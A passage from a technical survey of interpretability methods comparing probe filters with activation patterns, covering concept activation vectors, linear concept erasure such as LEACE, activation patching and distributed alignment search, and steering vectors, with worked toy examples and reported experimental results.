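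A penalty that sets most weights to zero doesn't make a filter show where the signal is, because a filter can have few nonzero weights even when the signal is spread across many features. In Cai and Liu's case, with unit variances and a correlation of 0.8, the filter is (1, 0) and the pattern is (1, 0.8), so the second feature carries signal but has zero weight.

Filters and patterns from real brain recordings can be checked against physics, because a single small source of current in the brain produces a smooth, predictable map of voltages on the scalp. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythms from 59 electrodes on a resting person, without using labels, and fitted one such source to each map. The fitted maps correlated with the patterns at 0.96 to 0.98, but with the filters at only 0.27 to 0.56.

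Standard software can now convert filters to patterns. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for example, uses the MNE-Python toolbox to do this for magnetic recordings of brain activity. The study keeps only the absolute value of each pattern entry because class labels, regularisation and correlated sources can affect the sign.

### Concept activation vectors

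Interpretability researchers ran into the same problem when they began using probe weights as directions inside networks. A *concept activation vector* (CAV) is a direction meant to represent a human concept, such as a sticking plaster in photographs of skin. Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs in 2018 as part of TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"). An experimenter collects activations for images with and without the concept, fits a linear classifier and takes its weight vector as the CAV. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) note in *Navigating Neural Space* that the classifier is usually a linear SVM, so a CAV is normally a filter.

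TCAV then tests whether the network's output for a class, such as melanoma, is sensitive to the concept. If $f$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer, $h$ the activation and $v$ the CAV, the sensitivity for one image is the directional derivative

$$\nabla f(h)\cdot v$$

which is the rate at which the output changes as the activation moves along $v$. The TCAV score is the share of images containing the concept for which this derivative is positive. A score near 0.5 suggests that the concept has little influence, and a score near 1 or 0 suggests a consistent positive or negative influence.

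The score therefore takes the rest of the network into account, but it can be badly wrong if $v$ is not the direction in which the concept moves the activation. Suppose the network computes $h_1 - h_2$ and the concept raises both entries equally. Its pattern is then (1, 1), and it has no effect on the output. If the noise is independent, with variance 4 in the first entry and 1 in the second, the filter is proportional to (1, 4). The derivative along it is −3 for every image, so the TCAV score is 0. In a set of images where the two variances are swapped, the filter is (4, 1), the derivative is 3 and the score is 1, even though the network and the concept's effect on it are the same. Pahde and colleagues found a similar dependence on the noise when they simulated a network of this kind and rotated the noise direction.

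The units of the features also affect the filter and the pattern. Multiplying one entry of the activation by 1,000 multiplies the pattern's entry by 1,000. In logistic regression without a penalty, it divides the filter's entry by 1,000, because the product of weight and feature has to stay the same. Rescaling the features before fitting helps, but Pahde and colleagues say that people who fit CAVs often skip that step.

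Their alternative is to use the covariance of the activations with the concept label, which for a yes-or-no concept is the difference of means. They tested it on image classifiers trained with artificial concepts. In a dataset of 25,331 skin photographs, they stamped text onto 1% of the melanoma images. In a dataset of 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, they brightened 20% of the images in one age group. They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape.

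The true concept direction for each image was the activation with the concept minus the activation without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier, the difference of means was closer to these directions than the SVM's weights were. The SVM separated the two groups of images better, however. The comparison of directions favours the difference of means almost by definition, because averaging the paired differences also gives a difference of means.

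The bird experiment avoids that problem. A network could recognise each class only by its defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. The difference of means gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible for all three networks tested. The filters did so for ResNet18, but not for VGG16 or EfficientNet-B0. However, this measure counts a score of 0 as fully correct even when the true influence is positive. The experiment also doesn't test whether a CAV wrongly flags a concept that the network ignores.

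Pahde and colleagues also used CAVs to repair the networks. They continued training with a penalty on the squared derivative along the CAV, which discourages reliance on the artefact, and then tested the networks on images that all contained the artefact. The table shows accuracy on these images, with the best of four filters in each case.

| Network and images | Before repair | Best filter | Difference of means |
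|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, hand X-rays | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| VGG16, skin photographs | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet18, hand X-rays | 48% | 74% | 67% |
| ResNet18, skin photographs | 54% | 60% | 73% |
| EfficientNet-B0, hand X-rays | 46% | 50% | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0, skin photographs | 55% | 55% | 61% |

The difference of means gives the better result in five of the six comparisons, with standard errors of about one percentage point. It sometimes lowers accuracy on images without the artefact, and ResNet18's accuracy on such skin photographs fell from 84% to 76%. The gains were much smaller for artefacts that were already in the skin photographs. Repairing VGG16 for plasters raised its accuracy on affected images from 75% to 79% with the difference of means and to 78% with the best filters. For EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means lowered this accuracy from 82% to 79%, while the filters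 left it unchanged.

### From the filter to the pattern in steps

Fel and colleagues explain why such a penalty must use the pattern. When a concept changes by one unit, the activation moves by $a$ and a linear readout with weights $r$ changes by $r^\top a$, so the readout ignores the concept exactly when $r^\top a$ is zero. In the two-electrode case, the readout $x_1 + x_2 = s + 2d$ would satisfy a penalty along the filter (1, −1), but it still changes with the signal.

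They also place the two directions on a single scale. For a direction $v$ of length 1, let $R^2(v)$ be the squared correlation between the score and the concept label, and let $V(v)$ be the variance of the score. Stone and Brooks's continuum regression, from 1990, maximises

$$R^2(v)\,V(v)^\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ here sets how much variance counts. At $\gamma = 0$ only prediction matters, and the solution is Fisher's direction. At $\gamma = 1$ the product is proportional to the squared distance between the class averages, so the solution is the difference of means. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the solution approaches the first principal component. In the two-feature example, the direction turns from (1, −0.8) through (1, 0) towards (1, 0.86).

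Fel and colleagues tested directions along this scale on Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In all 2,066 training images, the background matched the bird's class, so a classifier could fit the labels using either the bird or the background. They trained readouts on activations from DINOv2, an image model whose weights they kept fixed, and penalized reliance on the chosen background direction. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

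With Fisher's direction, this accuracy was about 61% for a linear readout and 63% for a nonlinear one. It rose quickly as $\gamma$ increased, levelled off between 1 and 2, and then fell. In their main experiments with the same fixed network, penalties along the difference of means gave more than 94%. Fel and colleagues suggest that Fisher's direction picks out coordinates where the activations barely vary, so the readout can still use the background through other coordinates.

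Sampling error may also have hurt Fisher's direction. The directions were estimated on a validation set of 512 images, which is too few for a reliable inverse covariance matrix when the activations have 384 entries. The difference of means doesn't need this inverse, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap would remain with unlimited data.

The same distinction applies to a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a network trained without labels to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how much of each direction an activation contains, and its decoder adds up the directions in those amounts. Fel and colleagues point out that the encoder acts as a filter and the decoder as a pattern.

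For example, suppose every activation is a sum of the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) in varying amounts. To measure the amount of the first, the encoder needs the weights (1, −0.75), because these give 1 for the first direction and 0 for the second. The decoder uses (1, 0) for the first direction. The encoder's weights and the decoder's direction would match only if the two dictionary directions were perpendicular. A real dictionary usually has more directions than the activation has entries, so the encoder can't cancel all the others exactly, but its weights still depend on which directions tend to occur together. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend using the encoder's weights to detect a concept and the decoder's direction to change or penalise it.

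### Is crediting a suppressor a mistake?

Many methods for explaining a model's predictions give each input feature an importance score. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what a range of these methods do with a suppressor, using two Gaussian classes like those in the two-feature example. "XAI" stands for explainable AI. For the classifier $x_1 - 0.8x_2$, several of the methods they studied treat the second feature as follows:

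| Method | What it measures | Result for the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the score per unit of the feature | −0.8 |
| SHAP, assuming independent features | Feature's share of one item's score | $-0.8\,x_2$ |
| Permutation importance | Rise in error after shuffling the feature | From 20.2% to 34.8% |
| Marginal plot | Average score among items with a given value of the feature | No change with $x_2$ |
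| Pattern | Covariance of the feature with the score | 0 |

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) counts crediting the suppressor as a false positive, and proposes that a method should assign importance to a feature only if it is statistically associated with the label. Its argument is based on how people use explanations. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading, and an explanation that highlights age may lead a doctor to believe age is a risk factor. Likewise, a hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute to remove that attribute's influence from another feature.

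The reply is that the classifier does use the suppressor, $x_2$. Raising $x_2$ by 1 while holding $x_1$ fixed lowers the score by 0.8, and removing $x_2$ raises the error to 30.9%. Researchers who judge explanations by "faithfulness" take this view, since they check whether removing the highlighted features makes the model's predictions worse. The classifier also relies on $x_2$ under the definition of reliance used for networks.

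Haufe and colleagues answer that "using a feature" is ambiguous, as the two electrodes show. If the heart beats harder, $d$ rises in both recordings and the score $x_1 - x_2$ stays the same, because subtracting the second recording cancels the disturbance. If someone edits only the second recording, the score changes. In the two-feature example, an item with $x_2$ one unit higher has $x_1$ 0.8 units higher on average, so the average score doesn't change, even though $x_2$ appears in the formula.

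Both sides have their facts right, but they are answering different questions. The classifier's output depends on the value of $x_2$, although $x_2$ does not differ between the classes in the data. A biologist looking for markers of a disease needs to know which features differ between the classes, while an engineer deciding which sensors to remove needs to know which features the classifier uses. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to know all the features a model uses, but they object when people assume that those features also differ between the classes.

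Their requirement applies to each feature separately, which is a problem when features matter only in combination. For example, the class can depend entirely on whether two features have the same sign, even though neither feature alone is associated with the class. A method that met the requirement could not assign importance to either feature. Wilming and colleagues say that nonlinear cases still need a clear definition of importance. They also note that real suppressors will rarely be completely unrelated to the label, and that it is unclear how much importance to give those that are related to it.

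### The probed network is a separate model

In this dispute, the classifier whose weights are being interpreted is also the model that people want to explain. When we probe a network, we want to explain the network, but the classifier is the probe. As with the two résumé screeners, neither the probe's filter nor its pattern depends on how the network computes its output.

Suppose a network's activation is $(s+d,\ d)$, like the two electrode recordings. A probe for $s$ has the filter (1, −1) and the pattern (1, 0). The table lists three outputs that the later layers might compute and how much each changes when we add the filter or the pattern to the activation.

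| Network's output | Change after adding the filter | Change after adding the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2 = s$ | 2 | 1 |
| $x_2 = d$ | −1 | 0 |
| $x_1 + x_2 = s + 2d$ | 0 | 1 |

Moving along the filter changes the second output, which doesn't depend on $s$, and leaves the third unchanged, although it does depend on $s$. Moving along the pattern gives the right answer each time, because it raises $s$ by 1 and leaves $d$ unchanged. This works only if $s$ and $d$ vary independently in the data. Otherwise, the pattern would include part of the disturbance.

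## Methods that test reliance by changing the model's activations

A gender probe would give the same result for both résumé screeners, because fitting it requires only activations and labels. The same is true of a probe fitted at any layer where two networks produce identical activations, even if their later layers compute the output differently.

Suppose the two features of the earlier example are the activation in each of two networks. Network A outputs $x_1$ and network B outputs $x_1 - 0.8x_2$. In both, a linear probe for the class has weights proportional to (1, −0.8) and an error of 20.2%. The probe's weights match B's, but A doesn't use $x_2$. Raising $x_2$ by 1 while holding $x_1$ fixed distinguishes the networks, because it lowers B's output by 0.8 and leaves A's unchanged.

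To test whether a model's later layers use a concept, researchers calculate how a small change in the activation would affect the output, delete the concept from the activation, replace part of the activation with the corresponding part from another input's activation, or add a vector to it.

### Gradients along a direction

The test that needs the least computation is TCAV's derivative, $\nabla s(h)\cdot v$, where $s$ is the output, $h$ the activation and $v$ a direction of length 1. It takes one backward pass through the later layers to compute the gradient and does not change the activation.

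The gradient is (1, 0) for network A and (1, −0.8) for network B. Its dot product with the second feature's direction is 0 for A and −0.8 for B. Its dot product with the difference of means is 1 for both, which is also correct, because changing the class without changing the noise moves the activation by (1, 0) and raises both outputs by 1. The networks rely equally on the class but differ in how much they rely on the second feature, so the result depends on which direction the analyst tests.

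A gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in an activation. Let $c$ be the activation's position along $v$, and suppose the output is $\max(0, c-1)$. At $c = 0$ the gradient is zero, but moving to $c = 3$ raises the output to 2. Fel and colleagues list several alternatives. One sets $c$ to zero and records the change in the output, and another replaces $c$ with its value for a different input. A third multiplies the gradient by $c$, but this always gives a score of zero at $c = 0, even if the gradient there is large. All these measures agree on whether the output depends on $v$ if the output is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, but they can disagree in a nonlinear network.

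### Erasing a concept

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) proposed deleting a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's activations and then letting the model finish its prediction. If this damages the predictions much more than deleting as many random directions as were deleted for the property, the model probably relied on the property.

Deleting the direction that a probe has found usually doesn't remove all the linearly readable information about the class. In the two-feature example, after projecting out (1, −0.8), the class averages still differ by 0.47 standard deviations along the perpendicular direction (0.8, 1), and a new linear classifier has an error of 40.7%. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out* (2020), therefore repeatedly fits a classifier and projects out its direction, fitting each new classifier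 to what remains. In the example, the second round would delete the only direction left. R-LACE, from *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), fixes the number of directions in advance and looks for them by alternating between gradient steps that adjust a linear predictor to lower its loss and steps that adjust the projection to raise that loss.

For two classes, a single projection is enough. Projecting out the difference of means, (1, 0), leaves only $x_2$, which has the same distribution in both classes, so the error is 50%. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) recommended this projection in place of INLP, and *LEACE* (2023) proved that an edit $x \mapsto Px + b$ defeats every linear reader of a two-class concept if and only if

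$$P\delta = 0$$

Removing the difference between the class means is necessary and sufficient to defeat every linear classifier. "Defeat" means that, for any convex loss, no weighted sum of the activations plus a constant achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess.

If the edited class averages are equal, a linear classifier can't beat a constant guess, because the loss is convex. The average loss over a class is at least the loss at that class's average score, so when both classes have the same average score, the classifier does no better than if it gave every item that score. Equal averages are also necessary. At the best constant guess, where all weights are zero, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the weights is proportional to the difference between the edited class averages. Unless that difference is zero, a small step in the weights lowers the loss.

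Many edits meet this condition, and the LEACE method chooses the one that changes the activations least on average. For two classes its formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \delta\;\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma_x^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma_x^{-1}\delta}$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of all the data and $\mu$ their average. The fraction measures the concept with Fisher's weights, and the subtraction runs along the difference of means, so the edit uses the filter to read and the pattern to remove. In the two-feature example, it turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(0.5 + 0.8x_2,\ x_2)$, replacing the first feature with its best linear prediction from the second. The mean squared change is 0.61, compared with 1.25 for setting $x_1$ to its average of 0.5.

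Projecting out the probe's direction does more harm, because it turns the second feature into $0.49x_1 + 0.61x_2$, which differs between the classes by 0.49 on average. If a network outputs $x_2$, this edit makes its output depend on the class, which it didn't before.

INLP can also remove a lot of information unrelated to the concept. *LEACE* repeats the amnesic probing experiment on BERT, a language model with 768 entries per activation, and compares 20 rounds of INLP with its own method for deleting part-of-speech information. INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common tag. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Deletion did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE.

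### What linear erasure leaves behind

The guarantee covers convex losses, and the number of mistakes is not one. The earlier classes, with equal means but variances of 1 and 9, already meet LEACE's condition, yet a single cut-off classifies them with an error of 37.9%. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that a linear score can still rank items of the two classes better than chance after erasure.

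Nonlinear readers can recover more, because erasing the difference of means can leave the classes with different covariances. Suppose that after erasure both features have mean 0 and variance 1 in each class, but their correlation is 0.8 in class 1 and −0.8 in class 2. The sum $x_1 + x_2$ then has variance 3.6 in class 1 and 0.4 in class 2. Its absolute value equals $\max(0, x_1+x_2) + \max(0, -x_1-x_2)$, which is the sum of two ReLU units, the most common kind of unit in neural networks. A linear reader of those two units would have an error of 25.8%, so the next layer can make the class linearly readable again.

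Fel and colleagues used LEACE at layer 9 of DINOv2 to erase information about whether bird photographs had land or water backgrounds, while the network was still training to classify the birds. There, the original background direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could again distinguish the backgrounds. Training can strengthen such a nonlinear code, so the experiment doesn't show how much information would survive in a network with fixed weights.

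If erasing a concept leaves the output unchanged, the model may not rely on the concept, or its later layers may have restored it. *LEACE* addresses the linear part of this problem with "concept scrubbing", which erases the concept at every layer in turn and fits each edit to activations that the earlier edits have already changed. In a LLaMA language model with 7 billion parameters, scrubbing part-of-speech information raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, whereas erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69.

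Removing information that only nonlinear classifiers can use is harder. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) applies a version of LEACE, then learns a second projection that makes the classes' whole distributions similar. Deleting more dimensions also removes more of the other information. *LEACE* conjectures that no edit can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

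Side effects on other concepts need a separate check. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) trained one set of probes to edit BERT's activations and an independent set to inspect the result. An edit is *complete* if the inspecting probes detect the intended value of the target property, or no longer detect any value when the edit was meant to delete the property. It is *selective* if their predictions for other properties stay the same. Hewitt and Liang use the word "selective" differently. The target property was the grammatical number (singular or plural) of a sentence's subject, and the other property was the grammatical number of a different noun just before the verb.

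Every method involved a tradeoff between completeness and selectivity, and none was reliable at all layers. Deleting the property with INLP or R-LACE was much less reliable than changing it to the opposite value. This is a reason to prefer replacement to deletion, although the probes used to check for damage can detect only the kinds they were trained to detect.

### Copying part of an activation from another input

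An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, replaces a value with one that another input produced. The experimenter chooses a base input and a source input that differ in the property of interest, runs the model on both, and copies part of the source's activation $h_s$ into the base's activation $h_b$. Copying only the position along a unit vector $v$ gives

$$h' = h_b + v\,v^\top(h_s - h_b)$$

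The rest of the model then runs on $h'$. If the output changes as expected for the source's value of the property, this is evidence that $v$ carries the property.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns $v$, or a subspace of several directions, from many such pairs. Gradient descent rotates the subspace until the edited runs produce the expected outputs, while the model's weights stay fixed. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs for which the edited run produces the expected output.

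Unlike a probe, DAS can give different directions for networks A and B. Suppose the two inputs in a pair differ only in class, so that $h_s - h_b = (1, 0)$. Copying the whole activation then raises either network's output by 1. Copying only the component along the probe's direction, (0.78, −0.62), still raises B's output by 1 but raises A's by only 0.61. The direction with the largest effect in A is (1, 0).

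In B, however, copying along the direction (0.94, −0.33) raises the output by 1.14, which is more than copying the whole activation does. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if one splits an activation into perpendicular directions, the effects of copying each one add up to the effect of copying everything, at least for small changes. One direction can therefore exceed the total when another has a negative effect, and in B the perpendicular direction contributes −0.14. Copying along (0.94, −0.33) also lowers $x_2$, which is the same in both inputs, so the larger effect doesn't mean that this direction isolates the class better than (1, 0).

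The usual training loss for DAS keeps falling as the effect grows. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the direction DAS learned just before the output shifted the model's preference between two answers three times as far as copying the whole activation did. Training DAS to match the whole activation's effect removed most of the excess across 14 models. They recommend comparing the effect of any learned direction with that of copying the whole activation, which involves no fitting.

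DAS can also overfit. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used 1,024 pairs to look for where two versions of a model store the carry digit in addition. The learned subspaces took up about half of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, but on new problems the swaps produced the right answer only 1.6% and 12.5% of the time. Replacing the linear subspace with an arbitrary nonlinear map makes the problem worse. According to *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Sutter and colleagues showed that with such maps any network can appear to implement any algorithm. A linear subspace limits this freedom, and testing random subspaces of the same size shows how much of the score can be reached without learning.

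### Unnatural activations and dormant pathways

Copying part of an activation from one input to another can produce a combination that no input would. In the two-feature example, (−2, −2) is an ordinary activation for class 1 and (2, 2) is an ordinary one for class 2. Copying the first feature from the second input into the first gives (2, −2). Only about one class 2 item in 90,000 lies that far from its class average, and such an activation would be even rarer for class 1. Networks A and B handle it correctly because they are linear, but a nonlinear network's response to it may be poor evidence of how that network normally works.

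Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a particular version of this problem. They construct a network that turns a number $x$ into three hidden values and then an output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals $x$, and the signal passes through $h_3$. The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it *disconnected*. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it *dormant*.

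With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, copying along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2\cdot2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the source's output, even though $h_3$ has not changed. The edit works because the disconnected value $h_1$ differs between the two inputs, and copying along this direction adds part of that difference to the dormant value $h_2$, which affects the output. Copying along either value alone would leave the output unchanged.

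Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in a real model, GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives something to someone. The model should complete these sentences with "Mary". They swapped activations between sentences that differed only in which name came first, to try to make the model answer "John". Earlier work had found that information about name order passes through the residual stream, the running sum of all layers' outputs, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. An MLP is a block that expands the activation and then compresses it, here from 768 entries to 3,072 and back to 768, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected.

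| What was copied, at layer 8 | Shift from "Mary" to "John" | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Gradient direction in the residual stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |

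A shift of 100% means that the model favours neither name on average. One direction in the MLP produced a shift of nearly 50%, although copying the entire MLP activation moved the preference slightly the wrong way. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of its effect, as expected from the toy network. In the residual stream, the gradient and DAS both gave directions that worked, and Makelov and colleagues treat these as successes, although the DAS direction had a larger effect than copying the whole activation.

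Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along disconnected directions, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part. In the toy network, raising $h_3$ by 2 while lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing this disconnected part from the $h_3$ direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that copying along this vector gives only 20% of the original effect, so the test would reject the direction that carries the signal.

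However, that calculation doesn't rescale the shortened vector to length 1, which copying along a direction requires. After rescaling, the effect is 100%, both for this direction and for the supposedly illusory one. In both cases, the remaining vector points along the output weights (0, 2, 1), and copying along those weights always reproduces the source's output. A network with a single output is therefore too simple to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction between the network's directions is artificial, because rotating the hidden axes exchanges their roles.

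Wu and colleagues also regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything in the MLP. In their own runs, DAS flipped 4% of answers there and 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a task, so a shift of nearly 50% from one component is important even if it rarely changes the answer.

The comparison with copying the whole MLP activation is more informative than either argument because it needs no threshold or definition of a disconnected part, and it shows that the MLP's ordinary response to swapping the names does not push the model towards "John". The DAS direction shows what the later layers can be made to do, but it does not show what they normally receive from this MLP.

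In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may only make the model return one particular answer. They would instead fit a direction on many examples and test it on new ones. This test would detect a direction that works for only one pair, but not a dormant pathway that works for every pair, like the one in the toy network.

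### Adding a vector

In steering, the experimenter adds a fixed vector to the activation, often at every word, and observes how the output changes. The vector could be a probe's weights or the difference of means. The experimenter also chooses the vector's strength, and needs no source input.

A blog post by EleutherAI, a research group, gives a reason to use the difference of means $\delta$ when nobody knows how the later layers read the concept. If they use a linear reader $\beta^\top x + \alpha$ that predicts the labels better than a constant guess does, then $\beta^\top\delta$ must be positive, by the same convexity argument as for erasure. Adding $\delta$ therefore raises any such reader's score. No other direction has this property, because $\beta$ can have an arbitrarily large component perpendicular to $\delta$.

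In the two-feature example, suppose the network separates the classes using the score $x_1 + 2x_2$, which is poor but usable, with an error of 43%. Adding the difference of means, (1, 0), to the activations raises this score by 1. Adding the probe's weights, (1, −0.8), lowers it by 0.6, so an experimenter who used those weights to steer towards class 2 would push this network towards class 1.

The result guarantees only the sign of the change, and only for a linear reader. It does not determine how large the vector should be, and a large one can move the activation far outside its normal range. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) cites evidence that the effect of a steering vector varies between inputs and can fail after reasonable changes to the prompt.

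Steering can also change the output through a dormant direction. In the three-value network, adding 2 to $h_2$ raises the output by 4, although $h_2$ is zero for every input the network receives. To find out whether the network normally uses a direction, an experimenter also has to check whether ordinary inputs move the activation along it and whether the output changes when they do.

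## Experiments comparing accurate directions with directions that change the output

Fisher's rule, logistic regression, the difference of means and DAS can all produce a direction from the same activations and labels. Several research groups have used two or more of these methods to find directions for the same target, then intervened along each direction. The direction that classified best was usually not the one that changed the output most, but no method was best in every experiment.

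### Early comparisons: gender, truth and grammar

An informal experiment from 2022 compared two ways of erasing gender from activations halfway through GPT-2. Deleting the direction of a trained classifier, which is the first step of INLP, lowered a new classifier's accuracy only from 95% to 90% and hardly changed the generated text. Deleting the R-LACE direction lowered accuracy to about 50%, and the generated text sometimes referred to a man as "she". The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

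Some linear classifier can still tell the classes apart unless the difference of means is removed, so the R-LACE direction was probably close to the difference of means. Deleting a direction whose cosine similarity to the difference of means is 0.6 leaves 80% of the distance between the class averages. The evidence about the model's writing is weaker, because it consists of a few sampled completions.

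Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, measured how directions fitted to true and false statements affect a model's output. They fitted the directions to statements on topics such as which country a city is in, using Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. They then added each direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and recorded how far the model's answer moved between "TRUE" and "FALSE". A score of 0 means no change, and a score of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally does true ones, or the reverse.

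In the smaller model, the logistic regression direction fitted to city statements scored 0.13 on false statements and 0.19 on true ones, while the difference of means scored 0.77 and 0.90. In the larger model, the two were much closer, at 0.55 and 0.99 for logistic regression and 0.58 and 0.89 for the difference of means. Across four sets of training statements, the difference of means had the larger effect in 14 of 16 comparisons, although both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

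Marks and Tegmark explain the gap with a second feature that varies independently of truth but whose direction isn't perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction, which cancels the second feature's interference.

The length of the added vector probably contributed too. Each vector was scaled so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe output as the average true statement. In the two-feature example, this scaling gives a step of (1, 0) for the difference of means but only (0.61, −0.49) for Fisher's direction. A network that outputs $x_1$ would respond less to Fisher's direction partly because the step is shorter.

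A large effect also doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark fitted one set of directions to non-factual text with probable or improbable endings. In the smaller model, the difference-of-means direction from this text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, though it was poor at identifying true statements in general. They suggest it worked because the statements with probable endings in the Spanish test set are nearly the same as the true ones.

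In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) extended the comparison to 29 grammatical tasks and included Fisher's direction. In one task, they took an activation's position along a direction when the model read "The authors near the senators", copied it into the model's run on "The author near the senators", and checked whether the model switched from "is" to "are". The table gives the average change in the log odds of the two continuations for three of the nine Pythia language models they tested.

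| Model | DAS | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Fisher | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 0.27 | 0.01 |

Logistic regression beat the difference of means in all nine models, the opposite of what Marks and Tegmark found. The comparison slightly favored logistic regression, because for the six largest models Arora and colleagues reported the better of two probe settings. Fisher's direction did much worse than both. Arora and colleagues estimated it from 400 examples, too few to estimate a covariance matrix well in the larger models, whose activations have thousands of entries.

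DAS had the largest effects, but it can train a direction to produce arbitrary outputs. After Arora and colleagues adjusted for this, logistic regression scored higher than DAS in the six largest models.

### Why least squares puts weight on quiet directions

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how an accurate probe can point along a direction that hardly affects the output. They consider probes fitted to a continuous target, such as a person's birth year, by least squares or ridge regression, which adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights.

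The calculation is simplest if we describe each activation by its positions along the principal components. These positions are uncorrelated across the dataset, so the cross terms in the squared error vanish and we can find each weight separately. Let $z_j$ be example $j$'s position along one component and $f_j$ its target value, both measured from their averages. The weight $w$ on that component minimises

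$$\sum_j (w z_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w\left(\sum_j z_j^2 + \lambda\right) = \sum_j z_j f_j$. Dividing both sides by the number of examples $n$ then gives

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z,f)}{\mathrm{var}(z) + \lambda/n}$$

Ordinary least squares is the case $\lambda = 0$. Now take a component that has nothing to do with the target. Its covariance with the target is zero in the population, but in a random sample it is typically about $\sigma_z\sigma_f/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma_z$ and $\sigma_f$ are the two standard deviations. Least squares divides this by $\sigma_z^2$, so the weight is typically

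$$|w| \approx \frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma_z\sqrt n}$$

The less the activations vary along a useless component, the more weight the component gets. Ridge regression prevents this because its denominator can't fall below $\lambda/n$, so the weight shrinks towards zero as the variation decreases.

Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. An informative component with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target gets a least-squares weight of 0.25. A useless component with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically gets a weight of about 1.1, so the probe points mostly along the useless one. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the weights become 0.19 and 0.0001.

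The problem barely affects the predictions. The useless component's contribution to the prediction has a standard deviation of $|w|\sigma_z \approx \sigma_f/\sqrt n$, or 0.011 here, however small the component's own variance is. The errors from thousands of such components can add up, but a few with very low variance can dominate the probe's direction with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Birth years and belief states

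Emneby and colleagues tested this account on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They recorded its activations for the names of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999 and fitted probes to predict their birth years. To test a direction, they copied the position along it from one person's activation to another's and had the model complete "was born in 19". The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the decade the model then predicted and the decade in which the source person was born.

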